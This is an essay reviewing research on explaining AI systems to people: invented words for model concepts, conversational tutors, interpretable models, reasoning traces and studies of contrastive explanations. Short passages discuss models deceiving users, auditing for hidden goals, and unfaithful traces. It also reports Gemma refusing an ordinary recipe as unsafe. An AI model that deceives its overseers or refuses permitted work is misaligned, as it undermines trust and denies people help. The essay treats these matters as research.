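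The study had no user model. The researchers invited top players because they thought only experts at the frontier of human knowledge could learn such concepts, and gave each player different concepts to test more of them. Professional Go players may have learned from machines with even less guidance. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. These dependencies became stronger, bringing human play closer to modern Go programs. But the rise began around 2008, well before AlphaGo, and a historical trend can't show what caused it.

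### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles to get around the lack of a shared language. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose creating one by inventing words for machine concepts. A successful new word, such as "doomscroll", is precise enough to be informative and general enough to reuse. It also combines with other words more easily than a paragraph of description does.

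A new word may also stop people from assuming that a machine's concept is one they already know. OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather call the concept sentiment_M, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

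One objection is that existing words can describe anything if people use enough of them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but reply that the descriptions would be long and awkward to build on. This is a reasonable case for new words, but it is weaker than the claim in their title. They also consider the view that human and machine concepts will converge as models improve, but they expect the gap to widen once machines surpass people.

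Adding a word to a language model takes little training. The model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding.

1. The researchers add an embedding E_w for a new word w and freeze the rest of the model.
2. They write requests that contain the word, such as "Give me a w answer". They pair each request x with a response y_c that shows the concept and a response y_r that does not.
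3. They adjust E_w to minimise the average of a loss L(x, y_c, y_r), which is lower when the model favours y_c over y_r.

Since nothing else in the model changes, it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

To learn what Gemma, a small Google model, treats as a good response, the researchers had it score its own responses and trained a word, good_M, on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for an "extremely good_M" tiramisu recipe, Gemma produced an effusive one, but when they asked for an "extremely not good_M" one, it refused on the grounds that it could not provide unsafe recipes. Gemma gave the first kind of response an average score of 3.8 and the second 3.2. A person could learn that Gemma rates refusals poorly, although the difference is modest.

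In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven concepts, including short, flattering and incorrect answers. On average, using the word moved Gemma 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. They then asked Gemma what each word meant and tested its answers by using them in place of the word. Longer descriptions that another model compiled from Gemma's answers produced 83% of the change, while the best single-word synonyms produced 39%.

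Some of these synonyms make no sense to people. Gemma's synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers was "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini, a larger Google model, also gave much shorter responses to the same request. So a definition can work on models without helping a person understand the word. The substitution test cannot detect this, because it measures only how a description affects a model.

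The researchers also chose the seven concepts themselves and could already describe them in English. A further experiment used something closer to a real machine concept, which was responses that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer. With a new word, Gemma succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it had only a few examples. The experiment tested whether Gemma could learn the concept but did not test this in people.

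A new word may add little where English already has the words. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared trained words with plain instructions on another model. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instructions closed 94.8%. For answers suitable for children, the instructions did better, at 85.7% against 69.2%. Later work has also concentrated on controlling models. For example, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) trains a new word to stand for a harmful behaviour and then removes the word, so that users cannot trigger the behaviour by typing it.

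### A system that teaches its user

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that the system do the teaching. Interpretability is the study of how trained models work, and they define an agentic method as one that "proactively assists human understanding in a multi-turn interactive process". The system builds and uses a mental model of the user, which helps the user build a better mental model of the system.

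Teaching people the system's concepts through conversation requires the system to take the initiative, for example by offering a clarification the user didn't ask for. The conversation must also be long enough for each side to learn about the other. The system's model of the user can be explicit, such as an organised record of what the user has and hasn't understood, or implicit, as when a chatbot takes account of a user's earlier remark that they know nothing about gravitational waves.

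Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It learns that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then introduces a concept named "super_chess_37", sets puzzles to suit the player and answers questions. The puzzles should be just too hard for the player to solve without help, a range that the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development. Model reconciliation corrects the user's beliefs about the system, but this tutor would first have to teach the concepts needed to state the correction.

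### Must a system without a user model rely on luck or verbosity?

Kim and colleagues argue for a user model by imagining a system that tries to be helpful but has no information about what the user wants or knows. It can either guess what the user needs and rely on luck, or cover everything the user might need at great length. They compare such a system to a chatbot that needs constant reminders that the user is not familiar with string theory.

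They offer no data, but simple arithmetic supports their claim. If a new concept builds on six ideas and the learner lacks two, explaining all six takes three times as long as necessary. A system that picks two at random has a 1 in 15 chance of choosing the right pair.

The learner could instead say which two ideas are unfamiliar, and the system could explain those without estimating what the learner knows. Kim and colleagues would probably count this as an implicit user model, since they count remembering what the user has said. But almost every chatbot keeps track of the conversation so far, so by that definition chatbots already have most of what Kim and colleagues argue for. The system could also write for a typical reader, as textbook authors do, and let people skip what they know. Textbooks are verbose, but people learn difficult subjects from them.

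The argument for modelling the user is stronger when a concept is new to everyone. Learners can say that they don't recognise a word, but they can't report a misunderstanding they don't know they have. If a player mistook AlphaZero's idea for a familiar one, a good teacher would infer the mistake from the player's wrong answers. The teacher would then have a user model in the full sense, because it would include beliefs the player has never stated. It remains to be tested whether a system that does this teaches better than one that gives everybody the same puzzles and answers their questions.

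### Objections and what the proposal gives up

The approach depends on a cooperative model. Writing in June 2025, Kim and colleagues judged that most advanced language models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they saw this as a chance for people to catch up. If a model deceives people successfully, they recommend "inspective" methods, which examine its inner workings directly. They also suggest combining inspection with conversation by questioning a model while switching parts of it on or off, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. Contradictions between its answers and the effects of these changes might expose a deception. This method treats the model's answers only as claims to check against the evidence from inspection.

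A cooperative model can also be wrong about itself. Kim and colleagues accept that models have little insight into their own behaviour, and compare them to native speakers who cannot state the rules of their grammar. They hope that the user and the model can work out the answer together by trying different cases. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a model's fluent explanations may be unfaithful, and that asking it about its own limitations may introduce further errors. Such errors are particularly hard for learners to catch because they have little to check a new concept against, although chess players can at least test the recommended moves.

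Conversation follows the user's interests and confusions, so it may also miss an important behaviour that neither side brings up. Kim and colleagues accept this incompleteness and do not recommend the approach for safety-critical uses such as auditing a model for hidden goals.

Two people who talk to the same system will also have different conversations, so they will have no common record to examine. Kim and colleagues reply that the system can write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting. An example in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a summary may not be enough. In the example, a clinic fast-tracks patients with chest pain if they score at least 2. An abnormal heart trace adds 1, a raised level of troponin in the blood adds 1, being over 65 adds 0.5, and a clear cause unrelated to the heart subtracts 1.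 An older patient with an abnormal trace scores 1.5. When the laboratory reports raised troponin, the score rises to 2.5, and everyone can see why the decision changed.

The clinic in this invented example later adds a chatbot. When a physician asks what would happen if only the troponin result were normal, the chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture. Even if the staff record that reply accurately, they have no rule to check next time. A better chatbot might give a definite answer, but the staff would still need some way to make sure it stuck to that answer.

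Evaluation is difficult because the user's replies are part of the method, which Kim and colleagues describe as "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Every conversation is different, so results are hard to reproduce. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for users during development. To test human players, researchers could show them new chess positions, ask whether a concept applies, and compare their answers with the machine's. If the machine's answer is unavailable, researchers could measure whether the players' results improve.

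Even though conversations differ, researchers could still run a controlled experiment by randomly assigning learners to a tutor with or without a user model and comparing the groups' average scores. Four grandmasters would be far too few for this, but there are plenty of club players to recruit.

### Systems that come close

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that models can now explain their actions in English, which makes the talking chess tutor less far-fetched. But several systems that sound like agentic interpretability have other aims. One is *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025), a chat assistant for examining language models. The user uploads a model and might ask how it relates the word "she" to the rest of a sentence. The assistant rephrases the question, selects one of four analysis tools, and returns a picture with an explanation. It isn't designed to estimate what the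 user understands, and its developers report no tests with users.

Other systems take more initiative, but they use it for the analysis. InterpAgent, described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), proposes what a feature inside a language model represents, tests the hypothesis by experiment and revises it. Users can direct this work in ordinary language. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) adapts properties that make statistical models easier for people to read, so that AI agents can read the models more easily. Its evaluation of complete data analyses relies on scores from a language model, and the paper leaves testing how well people understand the results to future user studies.

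## Describing the system as it is, whoever is asking

An explanation that a system works out in conversation, or fits to a user's beliefs, will differ from one user to the next. Many researchers instead want an accurate account, the same for everyone, of how the system reached its decision.

There is a strong case for describing a system the same way to everyone, because what produced a decision is a matter of fact. If a defendant's risk score rose because of three earlier arrests, that is the reason whether the judge, the defendant or a journalist is asking. A common account also lets people check one another's work. A lawyer may notice that one of the arrests belongs to somebody else, while a statistician reading the same document questions how much arrests should count. An explanation for a single listener gets no such scrutiny, so it can become inaccurate. The explainer may leave out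 causes that would confuse or annoy the listener, and nobody else will notice.

### Models simple enough to read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, is the classic statement of this view. Rudin uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Developers often explain one by building a second, simpler model that imitates its outputs. Rudin argues that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users cannot tell which.

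Even a model that imitates another well may reach the same outputs for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of the scores from COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The simple model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history without using race.

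She would replace such programs with models that people can read. One of her examples predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
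4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only when it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County in Florida, its rule list had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

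The comparison is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that people could probably read it if its owner published it. Her claim that simple models are usually as accurate as complex ones is mainly about data with meaningful features, such as age and number of arrests. She accepts that complex networks have brought major gains for images, though she thinks designers can make them partly readable without losing accuracy.

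Her argument that explanations must be wrong applies to models that imitate other models, not to every explanation that leaves something out. When the rescue robot reports that debris blocks the short path, it omits nearly everything about its planner, but the statement is true and comes from the model the robot plans with.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that even approximate explanations can be useful. Scientists learn from idealised models that are strictly false, and patients rely on doctors whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a diagnosis. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher when the system highlighted the relevant parts of the X-ray. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that explanations of single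 decisions can reveal details that a general account would miss. These are good reasons to keep approximate explanations where they improve results on average, but they are less help to a defendant contesting a score, who needs the reasons for that score to be right.

### A language model with readable parts

Nobody can reduce a language model to four rules, but its designers can make part of it readable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs. They labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as sports or a formal tone. Just before the model chooses a word, it passes its internal state through a layer that represents these concepts. The score for a possible word y is then a sum:

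ℓ_y = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts do not account for. Suppose a word scores 9, of which "tourism" contributes 4. Removing that contribution lowers the score to 5, which anyone can work out without rerunning the model.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. In smaller test models, the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow as the researchers increased the computing a thousandfold. This is evidence against the common belief that making models readable must reduce their performance more as they improve, although Steerling-8B is still small.

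Madsen and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness from semantic faithfulness. An explanation can be accurate about causes and still mislead people through its choice of words. Suppose the part of the model labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. The number attached to it may correctly predict the effect of removing it, but a user who reads the label will misunderstand what the model is using.

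The researchers also say they do not make the whole model understandable. The sum shows which concepts favoured a word, but not how the earlier layers produced those concepts.

### Looking inside complex models

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal parts of a trained network to work out how it computes its outputs. Researchers look for circuits, small sets of connected parts that perform a task. They can test a circuit by removing everything else to see whether it still performs the task, or by removing only the circuit to see whether the network fails at it.

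*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies language models trained with most of their weights (the strengths of the connections between parts) set to zero. One task was to end a piece of quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The circuit the researchers found detects the opening mark, registers whether it is single or double, and copies that information to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. Across the tasks studied, circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Removing the few parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the model depended on them.

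*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and reports that researchers can individually explain a substantial fraction of a weight-sparse transformer's non-zero weights, which is not true of ordinary models.

If a user asks why the model ended with a double quotation mark, it is useful to answer that the text began with one. That answer is short and true, and it also explains why the model did not choose a single mark. But a researcher has to turn the circuit into that sentence, because most people could not use a diagram of connections. The circuits in this study also cover only simple behaviours, while users of a coding assistant are more likely to ask why it rewrote a whole function. For now, lay users benefit from this work mostly indirectly, when specialists use it to find faults or to check a company's claims about its model.

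### Reasoning traces as explanations

Before answering, some language models write a reasoning trace, a long text in which they appear to try ideas and correct mistakes. The trace seems to be an account of their reasoning that anyone can read. Developers train these models mainly by rewarding correct final answers, usually without checking the steps in between.

Kambhampati, whose address set out the human-aware programme, is a leading critic of treating these traces as explanations. In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), he, Valmeekam and colleagues use the neutral term "intermediate tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). They accept that these tokens improve answers but deny that users can rely on them to show why the model gave its answer. For example, the developers of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, drew attention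 to an "aha moment" in one of its traces. A person who says "aha" may have had a sudden insight, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the model has only added another token to its text.

Long traces in ordinary language are hard to check, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues used mazes in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its solution and a trace of the steps that A*, a standard search algorithm, took to find it. A checker could then test every step in a new trace. For comparison, they trained other models on the same mazes and solutions, but paired each maze with the trace from a different maze.

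| What the model trained on | Correct paths, familiar type of maze | Correct paths, unfamiliar cave-like maze |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Solutions and correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Solutions and swapped traces | 83.3% | 11.7% |

Training on traces helped a lot, even when the traces came from the wrong maze. Models trained on these swapped traces never produced a valid trace together with a correct path. When the researchers mixed correct and swapped traces in the training data, performance fell at first, then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. They suggest that traces help because they follow a consistent pattern, rather than because of what they mean.

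The experiment shows that a trace can be useful without making sense as an account of the solution, but it doesn't rule out that a sensible trace influences the answer. Among the models trained on correct traces, 97.7% of correct paths in familiar mazes came with a valid trace. In a separate test with less training data, that share fell to 51.8% on the hardest problems, which are the ones a user would most want explained.

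### Are readable traces the ones that help?

Developers might hope that the same trace could improve the model and inform the user. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested this with questions about events that overlap in time, such as which other job a politician held while in parliament. They gave four language models further training on 3,798 questions and tested them on another 950. They compared four kinds of trace:

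- R1's own traces
- summaries of those traces by another model
- explanations that the other model wrote afterwards
- short, correct traces that a program built from the relevant facts

R1's traces led to the most accurate answers in three of the four models. The program's correct traces did worse than the other three kinds.

The researchers then recruited 100 people, 25 for each kind of trace, to read five examples and rate them from 1 to 5.

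| Average rating | R1's traces | Summaries | Later explanations | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

(The paper calls these figures medians, but values such as 3.31 are almost certainly averages.) The traces that helped most models were the ones people found hardest to follow, and the traces they found easiest to follow helped least.

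This is good evidence that one text may not serve both purposes, though length probably explains part of the result. R1's traces were several paragraphs long, while the correct traces were a sentence or two stating how the events overlapped and which fact to use. Also, the ratings measure whether people felt they understood the model, which they could feel even if the trace had nothing to do with the model's answer.

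*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) also trained models on traces that were deliberately wrong but led to the right answer. One small model correctly answered 63.9% of questions about time after training on wrong traces, 52.9% after training on correct ones and 60.3% after training without traces. A larger model did slightly worse with wrong traces than with correct ones (79.3% against 82.0%), and correct traces were clearly better on a different set of questions. Neither kind of trace was reliably better across these tests.

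Kambhampati and colleagues also warn that traces create false trust. Their evidence is a study by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, in which people saw answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for them to check. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw R1's trace accepted 76% of the right answers, compared with 61% for people who saw only the answer. Judging by the published scores, the two groups accepted about 55% and 53% of the wrong answers. Traces therefore mostly made people more willing to accept correct answers, and the share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest among people who saw no explanation. With 25 people in each group, these differences may be due to chance, but they do not support the warning. But participants rated traces and their summaries as the least helpful for understanding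 how the model had reached its answer.

### The view that this is real reasoning

Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that a model is reasoning when it imitates thinking aloud, tests possible routes to an answer and revises them, even if it does not understand the subject as a person would. They cite a proof that models of this type can solve a wider class of problems when they write out intermediate steps than when they answer at once. They also accept that the reasoning is brittle, because the model lacks common sense and experience of the world.

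Studies of models' internals give this view some support. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews evidence that language models contain circuits for multi-step reasoning. It rejects the argument that a system trained only to predict the next word cannot be doing anything like thinking.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A trace can be essential to reaching an answer without faithfully explaining it, just as someone's rough notes may help them solve a problem but give a reader very little idea of how they did it. Kambhampati and colleagues say they object only to users reading the tokens as explanations, not to research into how the tokens help the model. Even if Kempt and Lavie are right that the model reasons, users still need evidence that the trace describes that reasoning.

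Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users only what seems to be a summary of a model's trace, rather than the trace itself. Kambhampati and colleagues add that traces may become harder for people to interpret as developers train models more heavily on correct answers alone.

### Establishing the facts, then choosing what to say

Human-aware researchers can agree that explanations must be true and still object that a true account explains nothing if nobody can use it, so they call such an account a soliloquy. Rudin partly concedes the objection, since her definition lets a model count as interpretable because it is "useful to someone".

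The objection is weak when the model is very short. A defendant can find the relevant line in the four-rule list and see why a neighbour got a different prediction. The defendant knows which comparison matters, so the system does not have to infer it. But nobody can search through 33,000 concepts for every word of an answer. A system could show everyone the five largest contributions without a user model, but a user might already take those for granted.

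This suggests a division of labour:

1. Researchers or the system establish what caused the decision, and test each supposed cause by changing it to see whether the decision changes.
2. They record the result in a form that other people can check.
3. The system chooses what to tell a particular user from that record. It can leave things out and use simpler words, but it cannot add a reason that the record does not contain.

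Both sides have proposed parts of this. Kim and colleagues suggest combining inspection with conversation, and Bhambri and colleagues conclude that explanations for users need separate training objectives or modules.

The first two steps take almost no extra work for the rescue robot, because its designers wrote M^R, the model it plans from, as a list of facts and actions. Model reconciliation can concentrate on what to say because every correction comes from that list. A language model has no such list, and for most of its answers nobody can yet supply one. If it tailors an explanation to its user, it may have only its own unverified account of its reasoning to draw on. Human-aware explanation therefore depends on describing systems accurately, perhaps more than researchers in the field acknowledge.

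The stages also overlap, because whether "sports" is a fair name for what a part of the model represents depends on how readers will understand the word. An explanation that gives only some of the true causes can also mislead a user, so the full record should remain available to anyone who wants to compare it with what the user heard.

The two views conflict on some decisions. Rudin suggests that the law might forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. No explanation of a black box would satisfy that rule, however well it suited the defendant. Her case is strong for predicting reoffending, where courts would apparently lose little accuracy by switching to a readable model. It does not yet apply to the most capable language models, because no readable model performs as well. She also offers a weaker rule, requiring anyone who introduces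 a black box to report how accurate a readable model is at the same task.

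## Whether explanations fitted to the user improve understanding and decisions

Everyone in this debate expects their preferred kind of explanation to help people, but they don't all mean the same thing by "help". Suppose a hospital gives its doctors a program that recommends treatments and explains its recommendations. To find out whether the explanations work, the hospital could check whether the doctors:

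- are satisfied with the explanations
- trust the program
- can predict what the program will recommend for a new patient
- choose better treatments while they have the program
- choose better treatments later, when the program is not available.

Satisfaction and trust are the easiest outcomes to measure because a questionnaire is enough, and many studies measure nothing else. They are poor substitutes for measures of understanding and decisions. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) gave people AI advice on choosing exercises. How much participants learned did not correlate with how competent they felt, and those who enjoyed the task more learned very slightly less (r = −0.09, on a scale from −1 to 1). Participants who trusted the AI and felt closer to it made more correct choices,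 but they also followed its advice more often when it was wrong (r = 0.22), which researchers call overreliance.

### An experiment on exercise advice

This experiment comes closest to directly testing whether an explanation works better when the system anticipates what people will think. Participants had to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. One such person, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and flexibility, and she likes to exercise indoors and in a group. Without help, people chose the best exercise about 30% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

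The researchers scored how well each exercise y suits a person x:

score(x, y) = w · g(x, y)

Here g(x, y) is a list of numbers for how well the exercise matches the person's fitness, goals and preferences, and w is a list of weights for how much each of these matters. The researchers estimated the expert's weights, w_e, from an exercise scientist's 322 comparisons between pairs of exercises. They estimated the layperson's weights, w_h, from the choices of 20 people, who each picked exercises for five characters. On new cases, the expert model's predictions matched the scientist's judgments for 86% of pairs, and the layperson model's predictions matched laypeople's choices 69% of the time.

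For each character, the fact is the exercise with the highest score under the expert's weights. The foil is the exercise with the highest score under the layperson's weights, leaving out the fact. The system then compares the two, using the expert's weights for both:

Δ = w_e ∘ g(x, fact) − w_e ∘ g(x, foil)

The symbol ∘ means that the system multiplies the lists item by item, so Δ has a separate number for each consideration. For Natalie, the fact is pilates and the foil is resistance training. With some invented scores, the comparison might look like this:

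| Consideration | Pilates | Resistance training | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds muscle | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Improves flexibility | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Suits her fitness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoors and in a group | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Positive numbers favour the fact, negative numbers favour the foil, and the explanation omits zeros. The language model GPT-4 turned the result into sentences. In Natalie's explanation, resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. A one-sided explanation lists every reason for choosing pilates, including that Natalie could do it indoors with other people.

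Buçinca and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five groups and analysed results from 628 of them. Each participant chose exercises for five characters without help, then for 14 with whatever help their group received, and then for five more without help. The researchers simulated the AI so that it gave the right answer for ten of the 14 characters and a plausible wrong answer for the other four.

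| Group | What participants saw | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted foil | The AI's choice compared with one that laypeople would probably make | 47% | 58% |
| Own foil | The AI's choice compared with the participant's, after the participant had chosen | 43% | 59% |
| Random foil | The AI's choice compared with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
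| One-sided | The AI's choice and the reasons for it | 39% | 58% |
| No AI | No advice | 32% | – |

(These percentages are adjusted for how well participants did before they had any help.)

People learned significantly more from explanations with a predicted foil than from one-sided ones. The effect was modest, at 0.35 standard deviations, or about 0.4 more correct answers out of five. People did not learn significantly more from one-sided explanations than from practising without AI.

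The kind of explanation made little difference while people still had the AI's help. They were right 56% to 58% of the time, whether the explanation was one-sided, used a predicted foil or used their own foil. People without AI were right 31% of the time, and always following the AI would have been right 71% of the time.

### How much was due to modelling the user

Unlike the one-sided explanations, the predicted-foil explanations were contrastive, and the system chose their foils by predicting what people would think. The random-foil group helps to separate the effects of these two differences, because its explanations were contrastive but did not use such predictions. Random foils scored two percentage points higher than one-sided explanations, and predicted foils scored six points higher than random ones. Taken at face value, these differences mean that three quarters of the improvement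 came from choosing the foil well.

That estimate is very uncertain, because the advantage of predicted foils over random ones was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). The true difference may also depend on the task. Almost any exercise meets some of a person's needs, so even a random foil was worth considering. A random medical treatment would usually be absurd, so comparing it with the right one would waste a doctor's time.

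The results for people's own foils don't fit the human-aware view well. If an explanation works by addressing what the user actually thinks, it should work best when the system knows the user's answer instead of guessing it, but the own-foil group's score did not differ significantly from that of the predicted-foil group or the one-sided group. Other factors may explain this. Participants in the own-foil group had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, and then read why the AI's choice was better. They felt less competent, less free and less connected to the AI than the predicted-foil group did. When they agreed with the AI, they got a one-sided explanation, because there was nothing to contrast.

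The system also used a single layperson model, averaged from many people's answers, instead of modelling each user. This model was better at the task than the people it represented. On a new set of characters, it chose the same exercise as the expert model 60% of the time, while an average participant was right only 30% of the time. Averaging cancels out many individual mistakes, so the model often failed to predict the mistake a particular person would make. When the layperson and expert models agreed, the system had to use the layperson model's second choice as the foil.

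A system with no user model might have done nearly as well. The AI's own second choice, which many existing methods use as the foil, matched the predicted foil about 63% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues did not test explanations that always used the AI's second choice, so it is unclear how much the layperson model added.

The system also did not use everything it knew about laypeople. It used the layperson model to choose the foil, but took the reasons entirely from the expert's weights. Comparing w_h with w_e might have shown, for example, that laypeople pay too little attention to flexibility. An explanation in the spirit of model reconciliation would correct that belief directly, which might help people with many characters, not just Natalie.

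The experiment is therefore good evidence that people learn more from advice when it addresses a plausible alternative. A designer can find such alternatives by surveying twenty people, without building a system that models each user. Buçinca and colleagues expect that people would learn still more from advice based on personal models, partly because laypeople's answers varied so much, but they have not tested this.

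Some people benefited more than others. With predicted foils, people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for those who scored low. A system that modelled only people's beliefs about exercise would miss this difference in how they think.

### What happens when the foil is wrong

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives a clearer example of a badly chosen foil. A BDI agent is a program that chooses its actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Suppose such an agent collects its staff card and uses it to get coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation of why it collected the card has six parts:

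- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, whose office also has coffee, was out.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

If the user asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the program keeps only two parts of the full explanation: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. The program drops the other parts because they would apply equally to the colleague's card. If the user doesn't name an alternative, the program keeps every reason that bears on any possible alternative. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated agents, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once full explanations had more than ten parts.

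Winikoff showed people short descriptions of a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. The 104 people in the final sample were divided into groups that received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, with median ratings out of 5 of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But participants rated their own understanding significantly higher in only one of the six situations, and the study did not test their actual understanding.

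In two situations, people who received a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce confidence. The systems in these stories behaved sensibly, so the lower confidence was a drawback, but it might have been an improvement if the system had been faulty.

When participants saw both kinds of explanation side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others. In one situation where they preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation gave the reason the robot had not tossed the pancake instead, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants had probably not been thinking about tossing, so the program had removed the reason they wanted. This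 supports the view that a contrastive explanation depends on finding the user's foil, the alternative they have in mind. But Winikoff proposes letting users state the foil, which doesn't require the system to model them.

Contrastive explanations may take effort to use even when they address an alternative the user is likely to consider. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with four experienced marine officers who supervised a simulated ship's collision-avoidance system. The system compared its proposed manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative that the researchers thought a seafarer would be likely to consider. For each comparison, it named the objective that its proposal improved most, such as the distance from another vessel. The explanations seemed to help the officers understand the system's objectives, especially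 when there were several other vessels, but they could also add to the officers' workload. Jose and colleagues suggest showing them on request or only in certain situations. Because the study had only four participants, its findings justify little more than further research on workload.

### Fitting explanations to different people

People also disagree about which kind of explanation is best. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) surveyed 698 people, who each read about one of six AI decisions, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation. Participants then ranked six explanations by how understandable, sufficient, useful and trustworthy they were, and by overall preference. The explanations included a list of all the causes, a counterfactual, and comparisons of the person with someone who had the opposite outcome, with themselves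 at an earlier time, and with similar people who had the same outcome.

The complete explanation ranked first on every measure, even though participants found it harder to pick out its important information. That counts against a general rule that people want only one or two causes. But the results varied with the decision. For a refused loan, people favoured the counterfactual explanation and the comparison with a successful applicant. When a driving app predicted a late arrival, a comparison with a normal journey did about as well as the complete explanation.

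Participants also differed from one another in their written comments. Thirteen disliked all comparisons, 14 disliked comparisons with other people, and 17 liked comparisons with people similar to themselves. Many preferred explanations that mentioned a factor they already thought important, such as income for a loan. A system that learned such preferences might please users by confirming what they already believed.

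These findings support fitting explanations to circumstances, but not necessarily to individuals. A bank knows it is explaining a refused loan, so it can choose a suitable kind of explanation without modelling the applicant. The participants judged explanations of decisions about imaginary people, and the researchers did not test the participants' understanding.

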